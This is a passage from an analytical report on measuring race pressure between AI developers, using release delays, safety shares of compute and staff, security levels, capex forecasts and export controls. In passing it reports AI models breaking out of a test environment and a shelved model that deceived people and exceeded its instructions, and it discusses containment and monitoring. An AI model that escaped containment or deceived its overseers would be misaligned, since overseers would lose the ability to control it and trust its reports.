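A delay may also shorten the American lead over China by less than the length of the delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. A Chinese company that relies on copying cannot use all of the six weeks to catch up.

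### Whether the restraint was costly

If a company loses nothing by delaying, the delay is poor evidence of weak race pressure, because even a company racing hard would accept it. OpenAI's best evidence that it lost something is its statement that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", along with its estimate that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But the company has not said how many days of progress it lost, and some of this spending would have been necessary even without rivals.

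Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. If investors had expected a serious loss of competitive position, the price should have fallen. However, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay may have relieved some investors. An event study would subtract the movement of the wider market and compare the rest with the stock's normal swings, but Anthropic had been public for less than two weeks, so there was hardly any price history to use.

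*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts this only in part. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

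Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic was giving up anything. One asked whether it had just finished pre-training a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that using the announcement as cover for a planned gap would be so egregious that somebody would expose it. Answering the first commenter's question would require Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision. The delay was real if that schedule had a pre-training run starting in November and chips reserved for it.

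### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI had strong reasons to pause that had little to do with the strength of its rivals. Its own rules required a slowdown in August, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. It also could not safely test models in an environment they could escape. And because companies can be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, OpenAI would have found a second break-in harder to defend after the first. A company under intense race pressure might well have paused for the same reasons. Still, the pauses are some evidence against the most extreme picture of a race, because they show that OpenAI did not simply rewrite or ignore its rules.

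Politicians were also applying pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the August slowdown with Senator Bernie Sanders's threats of action in the Senate. Anthropic's delay ends in January, when a new Congress takes office, and Amodei announced it in an essay proposing federal legislation. The company had recently faced protests outside its headquarters and a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that it was not a safe developer. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said in September that the shift toward safety would have downsides but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. A company that slows down may still be competing if restraint wins it public trust or friendlier laws.

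A company short of chips could give up less by pausing training, because the idle chips may be able to serve customers instead. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan by September 11, nine days before the second pause began. This timing does not show that OpenAI paused to free up chips, and demand for Astra cannot explain the first pause, which came before Astra's release.

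A comfortable lead is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's index in November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic worried less about China because American companies had made their models harder to copy, and that safety problems had already forced OpenAI to slow down by a similar amount. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, which is less than six weeks.

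If Anthropic slowed down because OpenAI had, its delay would be evidence of racing, because a developer with a positive reaction coefficient speeds up or slows down when its rival does. OpenAI's pauses came before Anthropic's delay, which is consistent with this explanation, but the only reason Anthropic has given is its own higher standards for security and alignment.

The two companies' statements about slowing down together also suggest that rivals matter to them. Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers at a staff meeting in September. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If a company will slow down by weeks on its own,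 but by more only if others do too, its rivals still partly determine its pace.

The August and September pauses are weak evidence of low race pressure, because OpenAI had an urgent security problem to fix. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, since OpenAI gave up a planned product, although a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions might have sold badly anyway. Anthropic's delay would be the strongest evidence, because it was voluntary and no incident preceded it, but how much Anthropic gave up is still unknown. Evaluators inside the company could check whether Anthropic really delayed the pre-training run.

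### Delays that nobody announces

Every case in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek may never have held back a model for safety, or they may have done so without disclosing it. By mid-August, Google had gone 175 days without a frontier release, which could reflect caution, a disappointing model or a decision to keep its best work internal.

Companies also choose which delays to disclose. They have good reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible and to hide those caused by failed training runs, though a delay is harder to hide when it follows a publicly known incident. The public record therefore likely overrepresents delays attributed to safety, and a rise in announced pauses could mean only that restraint has become better publicity. Calculating a rate would require data on the pauses that companies kept secret and on the occasions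 when staff proposed a delay and executives refused. Those refusals would be the most direct evidence of race pressure, but no company has a reason to announce them.

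## Estimating the share of resources spent on safety and security

A developer may work hard on safety without ever delaying a model, and that work uses staff, chips and money. The safety share is the fraction of any one of these resources that goes to safety work. If rivalry makes developers skimp on safety, as Rendall and colleagues argue, a developer's safety share should fall when a rival gets closer and rise again when the rival falls behind.

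The share of staff can differ greatly from the share of compute. Thirty researchers who study how a model might deceive people may need few chips, while two engineers can use many by running thousands of AI agents to look for flaws in a new model. The share of spending covers both kinds of work, but it also changes with salaries.

### How safety staff can double while their share halves

Suppose a developer grows from 500 employees to 2,000.

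| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 500 | 2,000 |
| Research staff, including safety | 250 | 500 |
| Safety staff | 50 | 100 |
| Safety share of all employees | 10% | 5% |
| Safety share of research staff | 20% | 20% |

If a developer doubles its safety staff while its total staff quadruples, the share of staff working on safety halves. But this drop can be misleading if most of the new employees work outside research, in jobs such as sales and support. An analyst looking for signs of racing should use research staff as the denominator, because hiring salespeople doesn't take anyone away from safety.

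A change of priorities shows up sooner in the safety share of recent hires than in the safety share of all research staff. If a developer with 500 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, hired another 250 and put ten of those on safety, the safety share of its research staff would fall from 20% to about 15%, but the share among the new hires would be 4%.

The same problem is more severe for compute, which grows much faster than staff. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the total grows 4x per year, a safety team whose compute doubles every year would have its share halved every year.

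### Whether following instructions counts as safety

Training models to follow instructions reliably makes them less likely to take actions nobody asked for, and also makes them better products. Counting this training as safety work can make the estimated share of a developer's resources spent on safety several times as large.

The most detailed rules for separating safety compute from capabilities compute come from people who want to limit how much developers spend on the latter. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. Instruction training would therefore not count as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much as capabilities rather than too little, because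 companies under a limit would relabel whatever they could as safety. Westover and Sheffield claim only that experts could apply their categories fairly consistently, not that the categories show what really improves capabilities.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example in which a developer uses 64% of its compute for research and development (R&D) on capabilities, 4% for R&D with minimal benefit to capabilities, and 4% for classifiers that detect misuse. Customers account for 21%, including 2% that feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. The safety share depends on how safety is defined.

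| What counts as safety | Denominator | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | All R&D compute | 6% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| The same, plus a quarter of capabilities R&D, on the assumption that it also makes models safer | All compute | 24% |

The narrow definition is better for detecting racing. A developer in a hurry has good reason to keep safety work that also improves its product and cut the work that doesn't, so the narrow share would fall first. The broad definition better measures the total effort that goes into making models behave well, whatever the motive. A developer that publishes only the broad share could therefore appear equally committed to safety while dropping the research that only safety justifies.

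### Where extra safety compute comes from

Even a well-defined safety share is weak evidence of how fast a developer is advancing capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, extra compute for safety delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers.

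Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, 4 for safety research and 36 to serve customers, then raises safety to 10. If the extra 6 units come from serving customers, safety's share of research compute rises to 14% (10 of 70). If they come from capability research, it rises to 16% (10 of 64). The two shares are almost the same, but the developer has cut capability research only in the second case.

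In Gan's baseline calibration, safety work that takes compute only from serving customers, and takes most of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. In the model, a developer could therefore accept much less risk without slowing down. The safety share indicates how much risk a developer accepts, and analysts need to record capability compute separately to learn about speed.

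### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing 20%.

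OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many people remember it as 20% of all its compute. OpenAI could therefore have kept the pledge while the share of its compute going to safety fell sharply. By one estimate (You), OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would have equalled about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. These figures assume the team received the full 20% every year. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over four years, each would be a quarter as large.

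OpenAI's broken pledge is good evidence that safety research was given lower priority when chips were scarce, but it doesn't show what the chips were used for instead. Using them for capability research would be clearer evidence of racing than using them to serve ChatGPT's customers, because OpenAI would have had to meet customer demand even without a close rival.

### Headcounts and publications

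Published headcounts are rare and cover different kinds of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had dropped from about 30 to 16. This count leaves out staff who work on misuse, so OpenAI could give a much higher figure for safety staff without contradicting it. The drop also came from people leaving, which is different from managers deciding to cut the team, though some may have left because they thought OpenAI was racing.

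Outsiders can also count how many of a developer's publications concern safety. These counts take little effort and can be repeated often, but they are hard to compare across developers because one may list every technical paper while another posts only selected results. If a developer stops publishing capability research to keep it from rivals, the safety share of its publications rises, even though secrecy is a likely sign of racing.

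### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure can't be compared with anyone else's without Anthropic's definition of safety.

A single week may also be unusual. If safety normally uses 6 of every 100 units of compute and a large training run doubles the compute used for everything else, the safety share drops to about 3%, even though the safety team has as much compute as before. A series of quarterly averages would avoid most of this problem.

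A small share of resources can still be a large amount. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If more than about 18% of that goes to R&D, and the July week was typical, Anthropic now spends more per year on safety compute than it did on all compute in 2023.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports its allocation of compute, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This implies that its present choices depend partly on what rivals do, although it doesn't show how much the safety share would change.

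Financial accounts are less helpful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, but the figure doesn't separate safety from other uses. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' interests against a public purpose of responsible AI development, but this duty sets no minimum for safety spending.

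Anthropic also has reason to present its commitment to safety differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that the company sounds like a normal business. In a policy post, the company has the opposite incentive. Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to go into financial filings or another channel where false statements create legal liability, which would give companies a reason to choose one figure and stand by it.

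### Auditing the split

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check regular reports on how developers use their compute. As Dean and Larsen describe the process, the company logs every job with its chip-hours, user and purpose, and converts different chips to a common unit. AI systems and people then classify the jobs. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the totals and describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An auditor checks the result.

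Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, auditors could easily confirm the change in their example of pacing, where capabilities R&D falls from 66% to 20% of compute. But the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities R&D. To tell whether safety work had halved, auditors would need to examine non-capabilities R&D much more closely, for example by checking every large project instead of a sample.

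### Why compute matters more when AI does research

When people did nearly all the research, the number of safety researchers was a reasonable measure of safety effort. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. How much research a team can do increasingly depends on how many AI agents it can run.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, each with enough compute for ten agents, and 400 capability researchers, each with enough for 50. Safety then has 20% of the researchers but only about 5% of the agents. A headcount would not show this difference. It also would not change if managers moved chips from one group to the other, which they can do in an afternoon.

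EconoTimes reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the July week, twice the share for safety. The two categories may overlap, since agents can do safety research, so an analyst would want to know how much of the 12% went to that work.

A small imbalance between safety and capability research can matter more if AI speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires capability progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, concludes from METR's report that the company has already crossed the threshold. If agents speed up capability research while safety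 work still waits for people to judge the results, safety work would fall behind even if its share of resources stayed constant.

### Security levels for model weights

Analysts should record security, which protects a developer's systems from intruders, separately from safety. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop, and gave rough budgets to illustrate those attackers.

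| Level | Attackers | Budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

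RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Developers' own standards don't always match these levels. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied its own standard, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminal groups but not sophisticated insiders, so it isn't clearly equivalent to SL3. Both documents describe goals, and only an outside team that tried to steal the weights could show whether the companies meet them.

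RAND's scale also leaves out containment, which became urgent in 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Containing a model requires different controls from keeping thieves out. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models could count as security, safety or both. Analysts should put containment in its own category, or a developer could count the same spending twice.

### Why more security can mean more racing

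A developer that fears misuse will spend more on security, but so will one that wants to keep rivals from copying its technology. Higher security spending could therefore indicate either a more or a less intense race. Security may also reduce the pressure to hurry by preventing theft, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows that the runner-up is far behind cuts fewer precautions.

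What a developer protects, and what it gives up to do so, can help show whether it is motivated by caution or competition. Tighter secrecy about training methods mainly keeps rivals from catching up. Cutting off internet access during training, as OpenAI did, is better evidence of caution because it makes the developer's own research harder. Anthropic also gave up time by delaying pre-training, partly to secure its weights, but better-protected weights would help it keep its lead too.

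The timing of security improvements can also indicate why a developer made them. A developer that tightens security after a break-in is probably responding to it, while one that does so whenever a competitor approaches its level, without a new threat, is more likely to be protecting its position. Spending totals would rise in both cases, so dated records of individual controls would be more useful.

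### Two figures without a trail

Machine-written wikis about AI contain two figures that, if correct, would fill large gaps in this evidence. The first is an alleged fall in safety budgets from 12% to 6% of research spending. The second, which the wikis attribute to RAND, is an alleged cut of 40% to 60% in developers' testing time.

Both figures would be very difficult to calculate. The budget figure requires spending data from at least two dates, using the same definition of safety. Epoch AI cannot even separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The testing figure requires knowing how long testing lasted before and after the cut, which developers and outside testers rarely publish. RAND's report on model weights is about theft, so it cannot be the source. Unless someone produces the underlying studies, analysts should leave both numbers out of their data.

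A careless reader, or an AI system writing another wiki page, could cite Anthropic's 6% estimate for July 2026 as confirmation of the budget figure. But that estimate covers one company's compute in one week, not research spending, and provides no evidence of a fall from 12%. The range in the testing figure is also misleading because it looks like a margin of error. The cut at OpenAI that the Financial Times' sources described was more than 95%, far outside that range.

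An analyst checking such a figure should follow the citations to whoever did the counting and record what they counted, at which companies, and when. If the citations end at a page that only repeats the number, the analyst should record the figure as "unknown". Finding the same number on other wikis doesn't confirm it, because they may all have copied it from the first.

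## Reading capital spending and computing capacity

Spending on data centres is much easier to track than spending on safety, because listed companies in the United States have to report their capital expenditure, or capex, every quarter. Capex is what a company pays for things it will use for several years, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. It excludes salaries and electricity. Auditors check the annual figures, and reporting false ones can lead to prosecution. Capex is therefore the best documented indicator of racing, but its validity is doubtful because companies also build data centres to serve paying customers.

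A data centre appears in a company's accounts at three stages. When the company signs a contract for chips or a building, it discloses a commitment. When it pays, the payment counts as capex. It then deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation, over the asset's expected life. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. A company can therefore report a large profit while paying out more cash than it takes in. Capex also reflects decisions made months or years earlier, so commitments and spending forecasts are better evidence of when a company decided to speed up.

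### What the largest spenders report

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' own forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars, except for the January figure for Microsoft, which is Fitzgerald's estimate.

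| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

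The four companies' commitments are much larger than their capex. Alphabet has promised $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) notes that some of these extend past 2031. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) takes that total from Bloomberg, which counts the four companies and Oracle and includes leases of up to 30 years. Much of this money will become capex when the companies pay it, so adding commitments to capex would count it twice.

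Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, has turned negative at several of these companies. Meta's was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Fitzgerald reports that Amazon's was also negative. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet covered the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

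Negative free cash flow does not by itself show that a company is straining to keep up, because zero is not a meaningful threshold. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow fell by $34 billion from a year earlier, and higher capex accounts for about $27 billion of that. But free cash flow would have stayed positive if Alphabet had not also put $17.4 billion into items such as equipment inventory and unpaid customer bills. Part of that inventory was probably AI chips that Alphabet makes to sell, which is a sign of a growing business.

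Totals for the same year also depend on what analysts count. In July, FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion of capex from the four companies and Oracle in their 2026 financial years. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports another FactSet estimate from that month, of nearly $800 billion, which included customer prepayments and finance leases. A finance lease lets a company use equipment now and pay for it over many years. Epoch AI excludes new finance leases when it compares spending with cash flow, because companies pay little cash when they sign them. A measure of racing should include them, since a leased data centre can train a model as well as an owned one. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will later lease the buildings. At most about $8 billion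 of that would appear as Meta's own capex.

### Which series to use

Spending and computing power tell different stories about the same boom. The table gives Epoch AI's growth rates for several series.

| Series | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies and Oracle | 1.7-fold | 2023 to early 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
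| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | One recent year |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Recent years |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Since 2023 |

Someone arguing that the race is cooling could point out that quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown only 2.5-fold a year since. The capacity to run agents would support the opposite case. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity grew 4.6-fold while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference arose mainly because new chips are much better at running agents than their raw speed suggests.

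The slowdown in chip sales is poor evidence that the race is easing. Epoch AI describes 2023 as a surge that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. Production also limits sales. If manufacturers already sell every chip they make, a company that wants to race harder has to outbid another buyer, which raises the price but not the number of chips sold. There are signs of such a shortage. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

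Computing power is the better measure of how fast the industry can advance, because it accounts for improvements in chips, while spending is the better measure of effort. Analysts have to attribute both to the right company, since frontier developers rent much of their computing power. Part of Anthropic's compute bill pays for data centres that appear in other companies' capital spending. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival SpaceXAI, so counting Colossus 1 toward SpaceXAI's effort would credit SpaceXAI with Anthropic's work.

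The best series for measuring a race between frontier developers is each developer's own spending on compute, regardless of who owns the data center. Developers have published few such figures, so for now the large cloud companies' forecasts of their own capital spending are the only series with enough dated revisions to test for a reaction. Outside forecasts are a poor substitute because they differ widely. The Next Web (2026) puts Wall Street's January consensus for 2026 at about $485 billion, while IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) had described forecasts above $600 billion as common a month earlier.

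### Why companies build

Some of the new capacity already has customers. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and a company with signed orders would build regardless of what its rivals did. But the customers include frontier developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic orders more computing power because the other one has, its supplier is only responding to demand, but the supplier's spending still rises because of a race between its customers that it isn't part of.

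Companies also build for customers they expect to have later. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and so has few outside orders for computing power. It told investors in October that its Muse agent was very expensive to run but should become highly profitable as computing became more efficient. Data centres take so long to build that a company that waited for orders would miss them. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, made this point at a Fortune event on October 12, 2026: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

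Cheap capital could also raise spending. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. If cheap capital were the main cause, construction should slow when borrowing becomes more expensive, and companies with similar credit ratings in other industries should also be building more than usual. This is hard to test because investors' enthusiasm for AI lowers the cost of capital for AI companies specifically.

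Of these explanations, only fear of falling behind amounts to racing. To support it, analysts most often quote Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told investors on July 23, 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Eight days later, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that he would rather build capacity before the company needed it than too late. Neither statement is clear evidence of racing, because each executive gave a reason that would apply to a company with no competitors. Pichai said that Alphabet could put surplus infrastructure to other uses, and Zuckerberg referred to long construction times.

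A monopoly that built too little would mostly lose time, because its customers would have to wait, whereas a company with rivals could lose its customers. In late October 2026 Amazon told investors that spreading its spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in". This suggests that Amazon doesn't feel free to choose its pace, but the remark doesn't show whether rivals or customers set it. An analyst should count a statement about underinvestment as evidence of racing only if the speaker connects it to a competitor. These calls contain little evidence of a race to superintelligence. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of the word on Amazon's or Alphabet's.

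### Testing whether companies react to each other's plans

If a company is reacting to a rival's spending, the reaction should appear in revisions to its own spending plans. An analyst can compare how much the company revises its forecast after a rival raises its own with how much it does so at other times, controlling for growth in the company's orders. The result is a reaction coefficient like those in Richardson's arms race equations.

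Suppose a company has historically raised its plan by $2 billion for every $10 billion of new orders. Its next four revisions, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| Quarter | Rival's increase, previous quarter | New orders | Own increase | Explained by orders | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

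The company raised its plan by an average of $13 billion after its rival's increases and $5 billion otherwise. Dividing the $8 billion difference by the rival's $20 billion gives a coefficient of 0.4. But the company also won more orders in the quarters after its rival's increases. The part of its own increases that orders don't explain averages $5 billion in those quarters and $2 billion in the others, which gives a coefficient of only 0.15. If some of the orders came from a racing developer, however, adjusting for orders also removes some of the racing being measured, so the analyst should report both coefficients and, where possible, separate frontier developers' orders from the rest.

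Between January and July, Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by 10%, and the midpoints of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges rose by 11% and 10%. The companies could have been matching each other, but stronger demand or more expensive components could also have produced such similar increases. Knowing the order of the increases would help distinguish these explanations, but the January and July figures don't show it. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) dates one increase to July 22, and its title suggests that Alphabet had already made another.

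On 21 October, Meta raised the bottom of its capital spending forecast by $5 billion, and a week later Alphabet left its own forecast unchanged. A week is too short to plan a data centre, so this is little evidence of whether Alphabet reacts to Meta. A better test would compare Meta's change with Alphabet's forecasts one or two quarters later.

Rivals' announcements can also contain news about demand. If Amazon raises its budget because customers are waiting for capacity, Microsoft may conclude that its own customers will want more too, and build more without caring whether Amazon gets ahead. Announcements that contain no news about demand avoid this problem. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October may be one, because it came from late deliveries by outside suppliers of capacity. A company that had been hurrying to keep up with Microsoft could slow down a little in response. But the same suppliers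 may also have delivered late to other companies, and $5 billion is too small a change to produce a visible effect.

Meta may be the best company to study, because it has few outside orders to confuse the result. Even so, in one year, four companies that each revise their forecasts four times produce only 16 observations from which to estimate 12 reaction coefficients. Pooling several years would help, but it assumes that the companies' behaviour stayed the same.

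### Public money and chip controls

Governments spend far less on AI than these companies do. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories. China's third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Alphabet spent more than either amount in the third quarter of 2026. The 2020 US defence budget included only $5 billion for AI research. A count of public money would therefore miss most of the American effort and would include money for chips that go into cars and phones.

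The timing of chip subsidies gives some evidence that countries are reacting to each other. China's first fund, in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, its second, in 2019, had about 204 billion, and its third had about 344 billion. Had the third grown at the same rate as the second, it would have had about 300 billion. The extra 44 billion might be a response to the controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed in October 2022. Two earlier funds are very weak evidence of a trend, but they show that China was increasing its chip subsidies before those controls. American motives were also mixed, since Congress passed its subsidies after a pandemic shortage of ordinary chips.

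Export controls are easier to date and openly concern a rival. The latest is a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad.

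The rule is good evidence that the US government wants to stay ahead of China, but it slows China instead of speeding up the United States. A government could also use such controls to gain time for safety, or for reasons of military security that would apply even without a race. Controls also don't rise and fall with other signs of rivalry. The remote-access rule took effect in the same month that Trump and Xi discussed joint guardrails, and it followed the looser rules on Nvidia's H200. If an analyst counted each tighter rule as plus one and each looser rule as minus one, the total could be zero in a period of intense activity. Recording each measure separately is better, with its target, its stated reason and the sales lost because of it.

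On September 29, 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced broad controls on rare earths, including case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each side suspended its measures for a year. The ten-day gap and the joint suspension make coincidence unlikely. This shows that the two governments react to each other, but the dispute was about trade in general, so it doesn't show that they are racing to build AI.

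Controls also distort other indicators. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. Someone looking only at the release dates would think that Moonshot was no longer trying to release models quickly.

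### What Chinese data allow

The same test applies to publicly traded Chinese companies. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would invest a total of at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about as much as Alphabet now spends in a quarter. Tencent reports its capex too, but said in November 2025 that its spending for the year would be below its earlier forecast because it could not get enough AI chips. As with Microsoft's cut, a shortfall caused by limited supply doesn't show how much the company wanted to spend. ByteDance and DeepSeek are private and publish no comparable accounts.

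Chinese government spending is harder to measure because it is spread over ministries, provinces and investment funds that mix public and private money. A fund's announced size is a target, and the fund may take years to invest that money or never raise the full amount. Analysts can use these announcements to tell when policy changed, but adding them up would overstate what China has spent.

Outsiders can estimate computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Official trade records miss smuggled chips, although comparing different countries' records can reveal some of them. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China through Malaysia. Estimates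 by location also exclude from China's share the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. If the new rule pushes those developers back to data centres in China, the country's measured share could rise while the computing power available to them falls.

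## Coding race language in official documents

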